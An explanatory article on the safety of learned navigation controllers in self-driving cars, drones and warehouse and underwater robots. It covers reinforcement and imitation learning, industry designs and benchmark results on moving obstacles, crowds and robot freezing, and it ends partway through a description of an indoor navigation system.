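# Safety of learned navigation controllers in self-driving cars, drones and warehouse robots

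## What is a learned navigation controller, and which machines use one?

A learned navigation controller is a neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next movement command: a steering angle and speed for a car, a velocity for a warehouse robot, or thrust and turning rates for a drone. Engineers train it on recordings of human driving, by trial and error in a simulator, or both, rather than writing its rules by hand. Roboticists call the resulting mapping from observations to actions a *policy*. They call trial-and-error training *deep reinforcement learning* (DRL), in which an algorithm lets the network act, scores the results with a numerical reward, and adjusts the network's weights to increase the reward.

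The older way to steer a robot is with a *classical planner*, a hand-designed algorithm that computes a path or a command from a map and measured obstacles. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which one module builds a map, another locates the robot on it, a global planner draws a coarse route, and a local planner follows that route while avoiding obstacles. A learned policy can replace any or all of these modules. In some of the benchmarks the survey covers, learned policies beat classical methods among dense obstacles and in narrow passages.

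The safety of a learned policy is hard to assess because its behaviour comes from training, and nobody can tell from the weights what it will do when a pedestrian doubles back, a camera freezes or snow hides the lane markings. Many machines in service also combine learned and hand-written parts, so a crash alone does not show whether learning played a role.

### From sensor to wheel

*Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge, 2026) describes a wheeled factory robot in enough detail for readers to follow a command from start to finish. The robot must collect finished parts from machines and carry them to a drop-off area without hitting anything, which is close to warehouse work. Two of these robots shared a 6 by 6 metre arena. The team left off the robot arms and simulated the machines' production on a laptop, so the robots only had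 to decide where to go and how to get there.

The cycle starts with raw sensor readings. Two lidars, mounted diagonally on the base, measure distance by laser and together scan the full circle about 34 times a second. Wheel sensors measure how far the wheels have rolled, and an inertial unit measures acceleration and turning rate. A Kalman filter, which is a hand-designed algorithm, combines the noisy wheel and inertial data with a prediction of how the robot moves to keep a running estimate of position and speed. Another hand-designed program then corrects the position by matching the lidar scans against a map that it builds as the robot drives.

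Software on the robot now assembles an *observation*, a list of numbers describing the robot's own position, heading and velocity; whether it is carrying a part; where each machine is and whether a part is waiting there; where the drop-off area is; what the other robot is doing, received over the wireless network; and a thinned-out set of lidar distances. The policy takes this list and returns a velocity along each of the robot's two horizontal axes. A low-level controller turns the wheels to match, under a cap of half a metre per second that the team set for safety. The cycle repeats with new readings as the robot moves.

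The policy is the only part of that chain that was trained. The position filter, map matching, speed cap and motor control are ordinary engineering. An error can enter before the policy receives any data. If the filter places the robot 30 centimetres from its true position, the policy computes a command for the wrong place, and only the lidar distances in its observation could reveal the mistake.

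The surrounding software also sets how often the policy issues commands. The team trained the policy to issue 20 commands a second, then reran it with the same weights in a simulation that included realistic sensor noise, at rates from 10 to 120. In the harder of two layouts, the robots sometimes collided at low rates but had no collisions in the ten runs at each rate above 20.

A policy's sensors limit what it can react to. A camera records brightness and colour, so it can detect a traffic light or a street sign, but estimating distance takes further computation. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026) lists changing light and occlusion as the camera's main weaknesses. Lidar measures geometry directly and works in the dark, but its distance measurements carry little information about what an object is. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed,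 and according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, it works through heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera. An inertial sensor measures only the robot's own acceleration and rotation. Some fast drones carry event cameras, whose pixels each report a change in brightness within microseconds instead of waiting for a full frame.

### The problem the policy solves

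Researchers usually model the robot's task as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. At each step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$, which contains everything that affects what happens next. The robot gets only an observation $o_t$, which depends on the state but leaves things out. It takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$, and the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, the next state doesn't depend on the earlier history.

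A policy $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)$ gives the probability of each action for each observation, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. (Some policies also take in a stretch of past observations.) Training looks for weights that maximise the expected discounted reward

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right],\qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

The expectation averages over everything random, including the starting layout, the sensor noise and the way other agents move. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma=0.99$, a common choice, and the robot issues 20 commands a second, a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps, or three and a half seconds, and a collision ten seconds away counts for roughly an eighth as much as an immediate one.

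Much of the safety trouble comes from partial observability. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports on a learned policy that steered a robot among visitors in an exhibition hall. A lidar-based detector supplied the relative positions of pedestrians, but not their velocities, gaze direction or any other sign of what they were about to do. Memory can recover some of the missing state, since two successive positions give a speed, but it cannot recover intention. A visitor about to stop and one about to step forward may produce the same observation, and the policy then has to pick one command for both.

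The designers state what they want only in the reward, which Abdalwhab and colleagues calculate by adding eight terms. The robot earns reward for collecting a part, for delivering it, and for getting closer to a machine or to the drop-off area. It loses reward as time passes, for leaving finished parts waiting while it has nothing to carry, for starting a collision, and for each further step in contact. The team made the penalty for starting a collision larger than the one for staying in contact, reasoning that real robots should avoid the crash in the first place.

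All of these are finite numbers, though, so the formula penalises collisions without forbidding them. A policy that maximises the sum will accept some risk of collision if that brings in enough deliveries. At the end of training, the two simulated robots together averaged 3.34 deliveries and 1.69 collisions per episode of 300 steps. The collision figure overstates physical contact, because the team counted any overlap of the safety circles drawn around the robots, whether or not they touched, and counted an overlap between the two robots twice. The layouts were random and some were awkward, but the objective itself also allows a trained policy to have some collisions.

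How does training find better weights? The factory controller uses a multi-robot version of *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). The current policy runs in many copies of the simulator at once, 256 in this case, and picks its actions with some randomness, so that it tries commands slightly different from its current best guess. A second network, the *critic*, estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. The gap between what an action led to and what the critic expected is the action's *advantage* $A_t$. PPO then changes the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so, by maximising

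$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\right)\right],$$

where $\rho_t$ is the probability of the action under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clipping keeps each update small. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, once the new policy makes a good action 20 per cent more likely than before, that sample gives no further credit, and the algorithm has to collect fresh experience before it moves on. After training, the critic has no further use: the robot runs the policy alone, without the randomness. *Soft actor-critic* (SAC), the other algorithm common in this field, also pairs a policy with a critic, but it reuses old experience from a memory and adds a bonus for keeping actions varied.

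Abdalwhab and colleagues completed seven such training runs in parallel on one workstation in about three and a half days. The same trial and error on physical robots would have caused a great many collisions, which is why nearly everyone trains in simulation. The drawback is the *sim-to-real gap*, the loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulator runs on a physical machine. It arises because the policy has learned the simulator's friction, delays and pedestrians, which differ from the real ones.

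### Reward or demonstration

In imitation learning, engineers record an expert, typically a human driver, and train the network to output what the expert did in the same situation. The method needs no reward function, it is stable, and the data are plentiful. But *SimWAM* (2026), a paper on a driving model, notes that the method limits learning to the recorded behaviour and reflects the overall quality of the driving only indirectly. A small steering error can take the car to a place in the lane where no recorded driver was. The network has no example to copy there, so its next error tends to be larger.

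Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the policy's own actions determine which states it learns from. *DriveZero* (2026) contrasts this with imitation, which uses fixed expert trajectories. A policy that drifts towards the kerb in training gets practice at being near the kerb. Reinforcement learning does need a simulator whose other road users behave believably and a reward that captures good driving, both of which are hard to get. Policies that learn only by driving among copies of themselves can settle into conventions that people do not share, and one line of work that *DriveZero* reviews adds a small amount of human driving to bring them closer to human conventions.

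Many current driving models combine imitation learning with reinforcement learning. *CLEAR* (2026) starts with a network pretrained on expert trajectories, then uses PPO on 100 million simulated samples to learn a correction to the path the network proposes. It did very well on simulator benchmarks, but nobody has yet put it in a car, and the paper lists transfer to the real world as future work.

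Reinforcement learning on real roads is rarer. Alex Kendall, who now runs the British driving company Wayve, and other researchers trained a lane-following policy in a real car by rewarding it for the distance the car drove before the safety driver stepped in. The system learned to drive in a day, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*.

### Learned part, learned whole

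A policy can be part of a larger system in several ways, and the choice affects safety about as much as the training method does. Shen and colleagues review designs in which a classical search algorithm computes the route and a learned local planner handles the obstacles along it. In other designs, the network only adds a correction to a classical controller's command. One system they describe uses the distance to moving obstacles to choose between a simple hand-tuned controller for easy stretches, a learned policy for complicated ones, and a cautious safety policy for emergencies. The survey calls such designs hybrids; *modular system* is the usual term for any design with separate parts for perception, prediction and planning.

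At the other extreme, an *end-to-end system* uses one trained network to turn raw sensor data into driving commands. Programmers do not define an intermediate format, such as a box with a speed and a turn signal for each vehicle, so the network can retain any information that is useful for driving. This also makes crashes harder to investigate. With a modular system, an investigator can check whether the perception module detected the pedestrian and, if so, whether the planner failed to respond to the detection. A single network has no such record unless its developers also trained it to produce one.

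The industry uses the term "end-to-end" loosely. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo prefers to use it for a way of training, in which error signals flow backwards through the whole system and adjust all of it together. A system with one component or five can be trained this way. Waymo's driving software is end-to-end in this sense, and its architecture is modular. So when a company announces an end-to-end system, it is worth finding out whether engineers can still read what passes between the parts.

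### Cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a Driver that steers the car, a Simulator that generates traffic and sensor data, and a Critic that grades the driving, all built from one underlying model. For each, Waymo trains a large "teacher" and then a smaller "student" that reproduces its outputs, because the teacher is too big to run in a vehicle or at the scale that simulation needs. In the Driver, one component combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned descriptions of them. Another, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle by the road. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path, which a separate validation layer checks before the car follows it.

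Waymo confirms that it uses reinforcement learning, in which the Driver practises in the Simulator and receives rewards or penalties for what it does. In a later post on its 200 million driverless miles, Waymo explains that replaying recorded traffic is inadequate because the recorded cars don't react when the Driver brakes or swerves, as they would in a *closed-loop* simulation. Waymo (2026) has since described a newer simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. It produces camera and lidar data and can simulate events that the fleet has never recorded.

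Waymo also has a slower training loop that begins on real roads. The Critic flags poor driving by the fleet, Waymo generates a better alternative for that moment, and the alternative becomes training data. This looks more like imitation learning than reinforcement learning, though the example to copy is synthetic. Waymo's cars do use DRL, but neither of the company's two long posts gives the terms of the reward, the algorithm, or the share of the Driver's skill that comes from reinforcement learning.

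Tesla went further towards a single network. The company once favoured a modular design because it was easier to debug, but gave it up because "codifying human values was really difficult", according to its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, as quoted by Understanding AI. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) count versions 12 to 14 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software among the main examples of the industry's turn to end-to-end learning. The software uses only cameras to sense the car's surroundings. The version Tesla sells to owners still requires an attentive driver.

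Tesla uses reinforcement learning to train its driving software. Its release notes for version 14.3, reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, list an upgrade to "the Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage of training". They mention added rewards for "better proactive safety" around small animals, and training on hard examples from the fleet. The word "stage" implies that there are other stages, but the notes do not describe them. It is also unclear from them whether any hand-written code checks the network's commands before the car acts on them. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* reports that Tesla trained the image-reading part of version 15, released to early users in November 2026, on millions of internet videos and shares that upgrade with its Robotaxi programme.

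Wayve also calls its technology end-to-end AI, but Shirouzu writes that Wayve, unlike Tesla, designed its system to work with many kinds of sensor. Wayve's cars began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service* reports that 15 vehicles were authorised at launch, each with a safety driver. The cars may not rely on a single network alone, because Wayve's own diagram of its architecture includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI looked for an explanation of what the sub-system does and found none.

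The companies disagree openly about which design is safer. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that a purely end-to-end design does not meet the company's safety standard for operating at its scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* notes that the standards Waymo wants for the industry would favour the company with the longest record. The technical argument does not depend on Waymo's interests, however. Engineers who know which objects were in a scene can check whether the perception component found them all, but they cannot run that test on a network without readable intermediate outputs. Understanding AI suggests that both camps probably exaggerate the difference, because without its fast object-locating component, Waymo's system would look much like its rivals' networks.

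Other developers disclose less. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a driving developer's simulator, which is itself a learned model of the world, and explains how a policy could practise in it with rewards for safety, progress, comfort and staying centred in the lane. It says these training details come from public research and do not describe the company's own training. The paper reports that internal road testers noticed improvements but gives no road-test numbers.

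### Drones and warehouse robots

For delivery drones and warehouse robots, surveys of the research give a general picture but cannot identify what runs in a particular fleet. In 2024 Tang and colleagues found that most commercial systems for wheeled navigation still relied on classical planners, which they attributed to the weak safety, interpretability and generalisation of learned systems. A learned policy had raced drones at the level of human champions, but most flight-control research had stayed in controlled indoor spaces without obstacles, and there had been few real successes outdoors. The most mature learned controllers in the survey belonged to four-legged robots, some of them built for last-mile delivery, but those controllers had learned how to walk, which is a separate task from deciding where to walk.

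In a survey two years later, Shen and colleagues still consider classical local planners attractive for warehouse and aerial robots, mainly because they are simple and need little computing power. One family, velocity obstacles, works out which velocities would lead to a collision and picks one outside that set. Another, the dynamic window approach, samples the commands the robot can physically carry out in the next moment and scores each with a hand-written formula. Shen and colleagues add that designers often keep such planners as the fallback in a system that otherwise uses learning.

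If nothing else is known about a warehouse robot, a classical planner therefore probably steers it, possibly with help from a trained network that recognises people in camera images. Using such a network does not make the navigation policy a learned one. This inference is weak, partly because it relies on a 2024 survey, and a statement from the operator or an investigator about a specific machine should override it.

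### What the evidence is about

Most published experiments test a policy mostly by itself. *CLEAR*'s scores come from a simulator, where nothing besides the policy can prevent or cause a crash. The factory robots ran on real floors, but at half a metre per second and for a minute at a time. Tang and colleagues grade such work on a scale from 0, for simulation only, to 5, for use in a commercial product, and note that many papers describe only one real-world trial.

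Incident records describe whole deployed systems. A crash report about a Waymo taxi concerns the Waymo Driver, its sensors, its maps and the validation layer together. A report about a Tesla in supervised use also involves the human who was supposed to be watching. A benchmark collision rate therefore predicts a fleet's crash rate poorly, because the fleet has safeguards that the benchmark lacks and meets situations that the benchmark leaves out. Similarly, a recall of a system that combines learned and other components is not by itself evidence against reinforcement learning.

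Even when a controller's design is known, it can be hard to tell which part caused a crash. In an experiment that Tang and colleagues describe, researchers put a learned cruise-control policy into 100 cars to smooth out traffic, and limited its commands with thresholds they had set by hand. If one of those cars had hit the vehicle ahead, the fault could have been in the policy, for commanding too much speed, or in the thresholds, for allowing it. The researchers would have needed a log of both to tell which.

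## Why do learned policies hit obstacles that move unpredictably?

A log can show which part of a controller issued a bad command, but some collisions with moving obstacles happen even when every command was right. A robot needs time to react and distance to brake. Suppose it travels at $v=1.5$ m/s, takes $\tau=0.3$ s to get from a sensor reading to working brakes, and then slows at $a=1.5$ m/s². Before it stops, it covers

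$$v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}=0.45+0.75=1.2\ \text{m}$$

in $\tau+v/a=1.3$ s. A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 1.95 m in the same time. If the robot can only brake, it has to start reacting when the person is still 3.15 m away.

The person's own movement makes up over 60 per cent of that distance. Slowing the robot to 0.5 m/s cuts the total to about 1.2 m, partly because the robot stops sooner and the person has less time to approach. Steering aside can take less room than braking if there is free space to steer into. Once the obstacle is too close for the robot to avoid it by braking or steering, no command can prevent a collision. Roboticists call this an *inevitable collision state*.

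Investigators can sort crashes by finding the last moment when some command would have avoided the impact. If the observation at that moment contained enough information to choose that command, the policy was at fault. Otherwise, the sensors or the approach speed need attention first.

Researchers mostly use rougher substitutes. In *RUMOR*, Martinez-Baselga, Riazuelo and Montano (2025) ran eleven planners through the same 500 simulated scenes and excluded any scene in which all eleven failed from the scores. The excluded scenes may still have had a way through, and the remaining ones still contained traps. The team therefore uses its success rates to compare planners, since nobody knows how close to 100 per cent a perfect planner would get.

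### One scan contains no speeds

A lidar scan is a set of distances, so a person two metres ahead produces the same scan whether walking towards the robot or away from it. If the robot and the person both move at 1.5 m/s, they meet in two thirds of a second if the person is walking towards the robot, but stay two metres apart if the person is walking away.

Designers can supply the missing speeds by feeding in several scans, by tracking each obstacle, or by using a lidar that measures speed directly. In *DCLP++*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained policies for a simulated rectangular robot, limited to 1 m/s, among 20 moving obstacles, of which twelve took the robot into account and eight ignored it. With ordinary lidar distances, the robot reached its goal in 42 per cent of 100 test tasks. Replacing distance from the sensor with distance from the robot's body raised success to 70 per cent. Adding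 the obstacles' true velocities, taken from the simulator, raised it to 76.5 per cent.

Knowing the obstacles' velocities therefore helped less than a better description of the robot's own outline. The 76.5 per cent is an average of two training runs, one of which gained 14 points from the velocities while the other lost one point. Wang and Zhang chose these two runs because training had collapsed in others, so the numbers are rough. A version that received only the speed along each laser beam, as a real speed-measuring lidar would supply, scored 67 per cent, slightly worse than a version with no speeds. Even with perfect knowledge of every obstacle's current velocity, the policy failed about a quarter of the tasks.

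One possible reason is that an obstacle's current velocity does not determine its future velocity. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues' controller predicts that each obstacle will keep its current velocity, and updates this prediction at every control step, which lasts 0.2 s in their simulator. If a person walking at 1.5 m/s turns round just after an update, the predicted position is wrong by 0.6 m by the next one. The tracking filter also assumes steady motion, so it needs further readings to estimate the new direction correctly. Frequent updates keep these errors small but cannot remove them, and in a tight gap an error of 0.6 m is enough to cause a collision.

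### Blind corners

A learned policy's observation does not include obstacles that the sensors cannot reach. Suppose a person steps out from behind shelving into the path of the robot described above, 0.8 m ahead of it. The robot needs 1.2 m to stop, so by the time the person appears, braking can no longer prevent the crash. The robot reaches the person's path a little over half a second later, still moving at about 1.1 m/s. The avoidable mistake was approaching the corner too fast, before the person was visible. Had the robot approached at 1.1 m/s instead of 1.5, it would have stopped about 7 cm short.

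Ordinary rewards do little to teach a policy to slow down at blind corners. *Beyond Visibility Limits* (Tan, Wang et al., 2025) compared two learned policies at a simulated blind corner, with a second robot crossing at 1.7 m/s on a course that guaranteed a meeting. The first policy, which had been rewarded for getting closer to the goal, cut close to the wall, kept its speed through the turn and hit the other robot. In corridor tests on a physical robot, it also collided with a moving robot at a corner.

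For the second policy, Tan and colleagues added a reward based on how quickly the lidar view changes. At each step they divide the sum of the lidar distances by the previous step's sum. A ratio near one raises the reward, and a ratio far from one lowers it. If a robot stays close to the inside wall of a corner, its lidar distances jump when the new corridor comes into view, and it is penalized. Slowing down and swinging wide makes the view open gradually. The trained robot did both and avoided the crossing robot in the simulated test and in the corridors. Tan and colleagues report individual trajectories but no collision rate over repeated runs, so the experiment shows how the added reward can prevent a collision but not how reliably it does so.

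### Crowds that politely give way

Today's crowd-navigation policies still rely on some assumptions from work done before 2025, although the results of that work are out of date.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method known as CADRL. They divided what there is to know about another agent into an observable part (position, velocity and size) and a hidden part, which includes its goal and preferred speed. A neural network $V$ learned to estimate, from the robot's own state and the other agent's observable part, how soon the robot would reach its goal. To choose a command, the program tries out many velocities $a$ and picks the one that maximises

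$$R(s_t,a)+\gamma^{\Delta t\,v_{\mathrm{pref}}}\,V(\hat s_{t+1}).$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward, $v_{\mathrm{pref}}$ is the robot's preferred speed, and $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the situation predicted for $\Delta t$ later, assuming the other agent keeps its recent velocity. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision, with a smaller penalty for passing within 0.2 m of the other agent.

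The other agent's hidden goal still affects what happens after that moment, so $V$ has to average over what such agents tend to do. Chen and colleagues generated the experience for learning $V$ by having two agents practise against each other, both running the same network, an assumption they call *reciprocity*. Their headline result concerned speed among agents that all cooperated. In simulation, the agents' time to reach their goals improved by more than 26 per cent over ORCA, a classical planner built on the velocity obstacles described in the previous section.

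ORCA's formula also assumes reciprocity, with each party making half of the avoiding movement. If a robot and a person meet head-on and need 0.6 m between their centres to pass, each is supposed to move 0.3 m aside. If the person is reading a phone and walks straight on, the robot's 0.3 m is too little. The robot recomputes many times a second, so it can adjust again, but it has less room each time. A network trained against copies of itself can learn the same assumption without anyone programming it in, because the copies made room during training when it headed for a gap.

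*Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a successor to CADRL that depends less on a fixed model of how other agents behave, and attributes much of its improvement in larger groups to this change. According to Shen and colleagues, researchers in 2018 used a recurrent network to compress any number of neighbours into one fixed-length list of numbers. *Attention* followed a year later, letting a network give more weight to some people than to others. In that design, a network encodes each person $i$, together with the robot and a coarse map of who is near that person, as a list of numbers $h_i$. It also computes a weight $w_i$ for each person, and the weights add up to one. The sum $\sum_i w_i h_i$ represents the whole crowd, and a value network like CADRL's uses it to rate possible moves. A person about to cross the robot's path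 can thus count for more than one who is nearer but walking away. Later models used graph networks and transformers. Shen and colleagues warn that all these models need accurate positions and velocities for the people around the robot, and can do worse when those are noisy or incomplete.

Xie and Dames (2023) changed the reward in *DRL-VO*. They point out that the usual collision penalty depends only on distance, so a person one metre away incurs the same penalty whether walking alongside the robot or straight at it. They added a term that penalises headings inside the velocity obstacles of nearby pedestrians, which gives the policy early feedback about likely collisions. They used the basic version of velocity obstacles, which makes the robot responsible for all avoidance, because pedestrians can't be programmed to share it. In simulated crowds of up to 55 people, their policy had a higher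 success rate and average speed than the classical and learned methods they compared it with. It also ran on a real robot on a university campus without retraining, although it had been trained only in one simulated building with one crowd size.

CADRL is still in use. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes a new policy trained on demonstrations from CADRL, which had access to every other agent's state. The new policy uses only local observations and messages between robots. Its training examples come from agents that coordinated with one another, so they are a doubtful guide to how people who don't coordinate will move.

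Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tested planners in 500 simulated scenes where the obstacles avoided each other but could not detect the robot, so they did not give way to it. The robot crossed a 6 by 6 metre space with 6 or 12 obstacles, most of them moving. The team ran every scene twice, once with exact obstacle positions from the simulator and once with a lidar tracker that suffers from occlusion and estimation errors. The table shows, for some of the planners, the percentage of scenes in which the robot reached its goal without a collision or a timeout.

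| Planner | 6 obstacles, exact positions | 12 obstacles, exact positions | 6 obstacles, tracked | 12 obstacles, tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA (classical) | 66 | 51 | 60 | 35 |
| Dynamic window (classical) | 69 | 44 | 70 | 46 |
| SARL (learned, the 2019 attention model) | 81 | 64 | 74 | 46 |
| SG-D3QN (learned, later attention model) | 91 | 78 | 72 | 50 |
| RUMOR (learned, realistic acceleration) | 91 | 72 | 70 | 46 |
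| RUMOR without acceleration limits | 94 | 82 | 78 | 58 |

ORCA did poorly, as expected of a method that assumes others will help avoid collisions. But the dynamic window approach, which assumes no cooperation, did about as badly, so that assumption can't be the whole explanation. The learned planners did better with exact positions, and all of them had trained among obstacles that ignored the robot. This is evidence that a policy can learn to do all the avoiding if the obstacles in its training do none.

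Most of the learned planners' lead disappeared once positions came from the tracker. The dynamic window approach, which uses the raw scan and ignores obstacle motion, matched RUMOR at 70 and 46 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the dynamic window approach, because the tested version could change speed and direction about twice as freely as RUMOR. Even so, a policy's skill at interpreting a crowd helps little if the tracker gives it wrong information about that crowd.

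### Faster or denser than in training

RUMOR's simulated obstacles moved at no more than 0.7 m/s, the robot's own top speed, and Martinez-Baselga and colleagues acknowledge that people usually walk faster. If a robot and an obstacle start two metres apart and move towards each other at 0.7 m/s each, they collide in 1.4 s. If the obstacle is a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s, they collide in under one second. A policy trained only on the slower obstacles may start its manoeuvre too late. The team argues that people slow down in crowds, and that its policy copes better with new situations because its input is a grid showing which of the robot's velocities are safe, whatever the scene looks like. In one trial, the physical robot passed between five people who had been told not to watch it. The paper gives no success rate for these real-world runs.

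*Unified Planning–Learning Framework for Robust UUV Navigation Under Partial Observability* (Deowan and Kelasidi, 2026) systematically varied speed and crowding. The robot is an underwater vehicle in a simulated pool, with a top speed of 0.6 m/s, about as fast as a slow indoor robot. A classical planner maps the pool from sonar and plans a route with plenty of clearance. A policy trained with PPO follows the route and handles nearby obstacles. The policy imitated a hand-written controller early in training and later trained without it.

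The team tested every combination of 4, 8 or 12 fixed obstacles, 0 to 15 moving ones, and six obstacle speeds from 0.2 to 3.0 m/s. The moving obstacles followed scripted loops and never reacted to the robot. With up to 8 fixed obstacles, up to 9 moving ones and speeds of up to 1.5 m/s, the robot succeeded in 82.8 per cent of runs and collided in 1.1 per cent. It had no collisions in 38 of those 40 combinations. With three or fewer moving obstacles, the average collision rate stayed below 0.4 per cent, even with the fastest speeds included.

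Performance fell mainly when the most fixed obstacles, the most moving obstacles and the highest speed were combined. Deowan and Kelasidi attribute this to physics, since an obstacle at 3.0 m/s moves five times as fast as the robot can. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The sonar reaches 12 m, and an obstacle at that speed takes four seconds to cover the distance. The robot can move over two metres in that time, so it should usually be able to avoid a lone fast obstacle. The results for three or fewer moving obstacles fit this, and suggest that speed does most harm when other obstacles block the space the robot would dodge into.

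Part of the rise in collisions may also come from how the team counts them. A run ends and is recorded as a collision if the robot comes within 0.1 m of an obstacle or if the predicted time to contact drops below 0.18 s. At the highest closing speed, 3.6 m/s, the second rule ends a run when the robot is still about 0.65 m from the obstacle. Some of the recorded collisions with fast obstacles may therefore have been near misses.

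A crowd of moving obstacles can also slow the controller down. One pass through the whole control loop, including the simulator, took 19.7 milliseconds with no moving obstacles and 38.0 with fifteen, against a budget of 20. The policy took about a tenth of a millisecond, and mapping, planning and simulation took nearly all the rest. The delay $\tau$ in the stopping calculation therefore grows in the scenes with the least room.

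### When every path looks unsafe

In the moderate part of the underwater test, the robot neither arrived nor crashed in about 16 per cent of runs. Deowan and Kelasidi report that wider safety margins could bring collisions back to zero, but with longer detours, more runs in which the robot got stuck, and more timeouts. Roboticists call the extreme case the *freezing robot problem*, in which the controller rejects every available path as too dangerous and the robot stands still or creeps.

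Chen and colleagues explain how freezing arises in a classical planner that first predicts where people will go and then plans around them. If three people, each half a metre across, come down a corridor four metres wide, they occupy 1.5 m of its width in total. If the planner allows for each of them drifting half a metre to either side, they block 4.5 m and the planner finds no path, although there is plenty of room. A learned policy can freeze without making any explicit prediction. If nearly every movement close to people was penalised in training, standing still becomes the highest-scoring command.

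Freezing is often safe for a slow robot in an empty aisle, but a robot that stops in a doorway blocks the way out, and a car that stops in a traffic lane becomes an obstacle for others. People may also squeeze past a stopped robot, which brings them closer to it than if it had kept moving.

The known fixes give up some of the safety margin. Chen and colleagues recommend planning for the fact that people react to the robot, so that its path can run through a gap that will open. This again assumes that people will yield, and it fails when someone is reading a phone. Xie and Dames mention an earlier reward that steered robots in the direction opposite to approaching obstacles, which made them slow and could cause deadlock in dense crowds. Shen and colleagues describe a design that predicts where the robot is likely to get stuck and adjusts the policy's velocity to keep it out of those zones.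 In another design, robots share their arrival times at narrow hallways and wait outside when one is likely to be congested. Both designs act before the robot is surrounded, so they need not assume that anyone will step aside. Some designers reduce the collision penalty, which makes some risk worth taking. The section on training examines this trade-off.

### Classical planners against learned ones

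Comparisons between the two kinds of planner are often unfair because each team tests under its own assumptions about sensors and obstacles. In *Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards*, Iceland, Tuisov and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds on the same task. A point-sized agent had to cross a field of 100 by 50 units while rotating hazards swept over parts of it like the jets of garden sprinklers. The agent moved one unit per step and could change only its direction. The hazards turned at a constant 10 degrees per second in half of the tests, and at speeds that drifted randomly between 5 and 15 degrees per second in the other half. The agent had information about either the whole field or only the area within 20 units of itself.

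The classical planner was A* for the predictable hazards and UCT for the random ones. A* searches a grid of places and times for the shortest safe route. UCT samples many possible futures and favours the moves that turn out well in them. In the results below, UCT had one second of computing per decision. The learned planner was a PPO policy trained further for each setting. Each figure is the percentage of 1,000 runs that succeeded.

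| Hazard speed | Agent's information | Classical planner | PPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Whole field | 100.0 (A*) | 85.3 |
| Constant | Within 20 units | 96.4 (A*) | 81.3 |
| Random | Whole field | 75.6 (UCT) | 76.3 |
| Random | Within 20 units | 74.8 (UCT) | 75.9 |

When the hazards were predictable, the classical planner clearly outperformed the policy because it used a regularity that the policy had only approximated through trial and error. When the hazards were random, Iceland and colleagues credit the policy with the higher success rate, but the gap was about one percentage point over 1,000 runs, which could be due to chance. The policy's real advantage with random hazards was time. It needed less than 3 milliseconds per decision on one processor core, and its routes were about a quarter shorter. When UCT had full information but only a tenth of a second per decision,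 its success rate fell to 52.1 per cent. With 2 milliseconds, it fell to 3.9 per cent.

The classical planner's advantage also depends on having enough time to compute. With limited information, A* had to replan as new hazards came into range, and the longest replanning in each run took 5.7 seconds on average. On a physical robot, the hazards would have turned another 57 degrees in that time. A classical planner is therefore the better choice when other machines' movements are known in advance and there is time to compute, as in a warehouse where every vehicle follows a published route. When motion is uncertain and the robot must choose an action within milliseconds, a learned policy is better.

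That second conclusion depends on which classical method the learned policy is compared with. Iceland and colleagues acknowledge that other classical methods, such as model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short stretch of the path ahead, might have done better than UCT. They also tested the policy only on the kind of hazard it was trained on.

They conclude that uncertainty about motion matters more than limited visibility. It did in their test, where the policy lost 9 points when speeds were random and it had full information, and 4 points when speeds were constant and its view was restricted. But a view of 20 units gives the agent 20 steps of warning, far more than a robot gets at a blind corner. The hazards also never reversed direction or walked towards the agent, as people do, and the agent could not brake, which most ground robots rely on doing.

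*EgoNav* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an indoor robot that combines the two approaches. The robot navigates using photographs taken along the route. A pretrained network compares the current camera image with the next photograph and proposes a point to head for. Hand-designed rules move the point if it is too close to an obstacle or in the wrong direction. The classical planner Falco then picks a path from a precomputed library, excluding paths that the depth camera shows are blocked.

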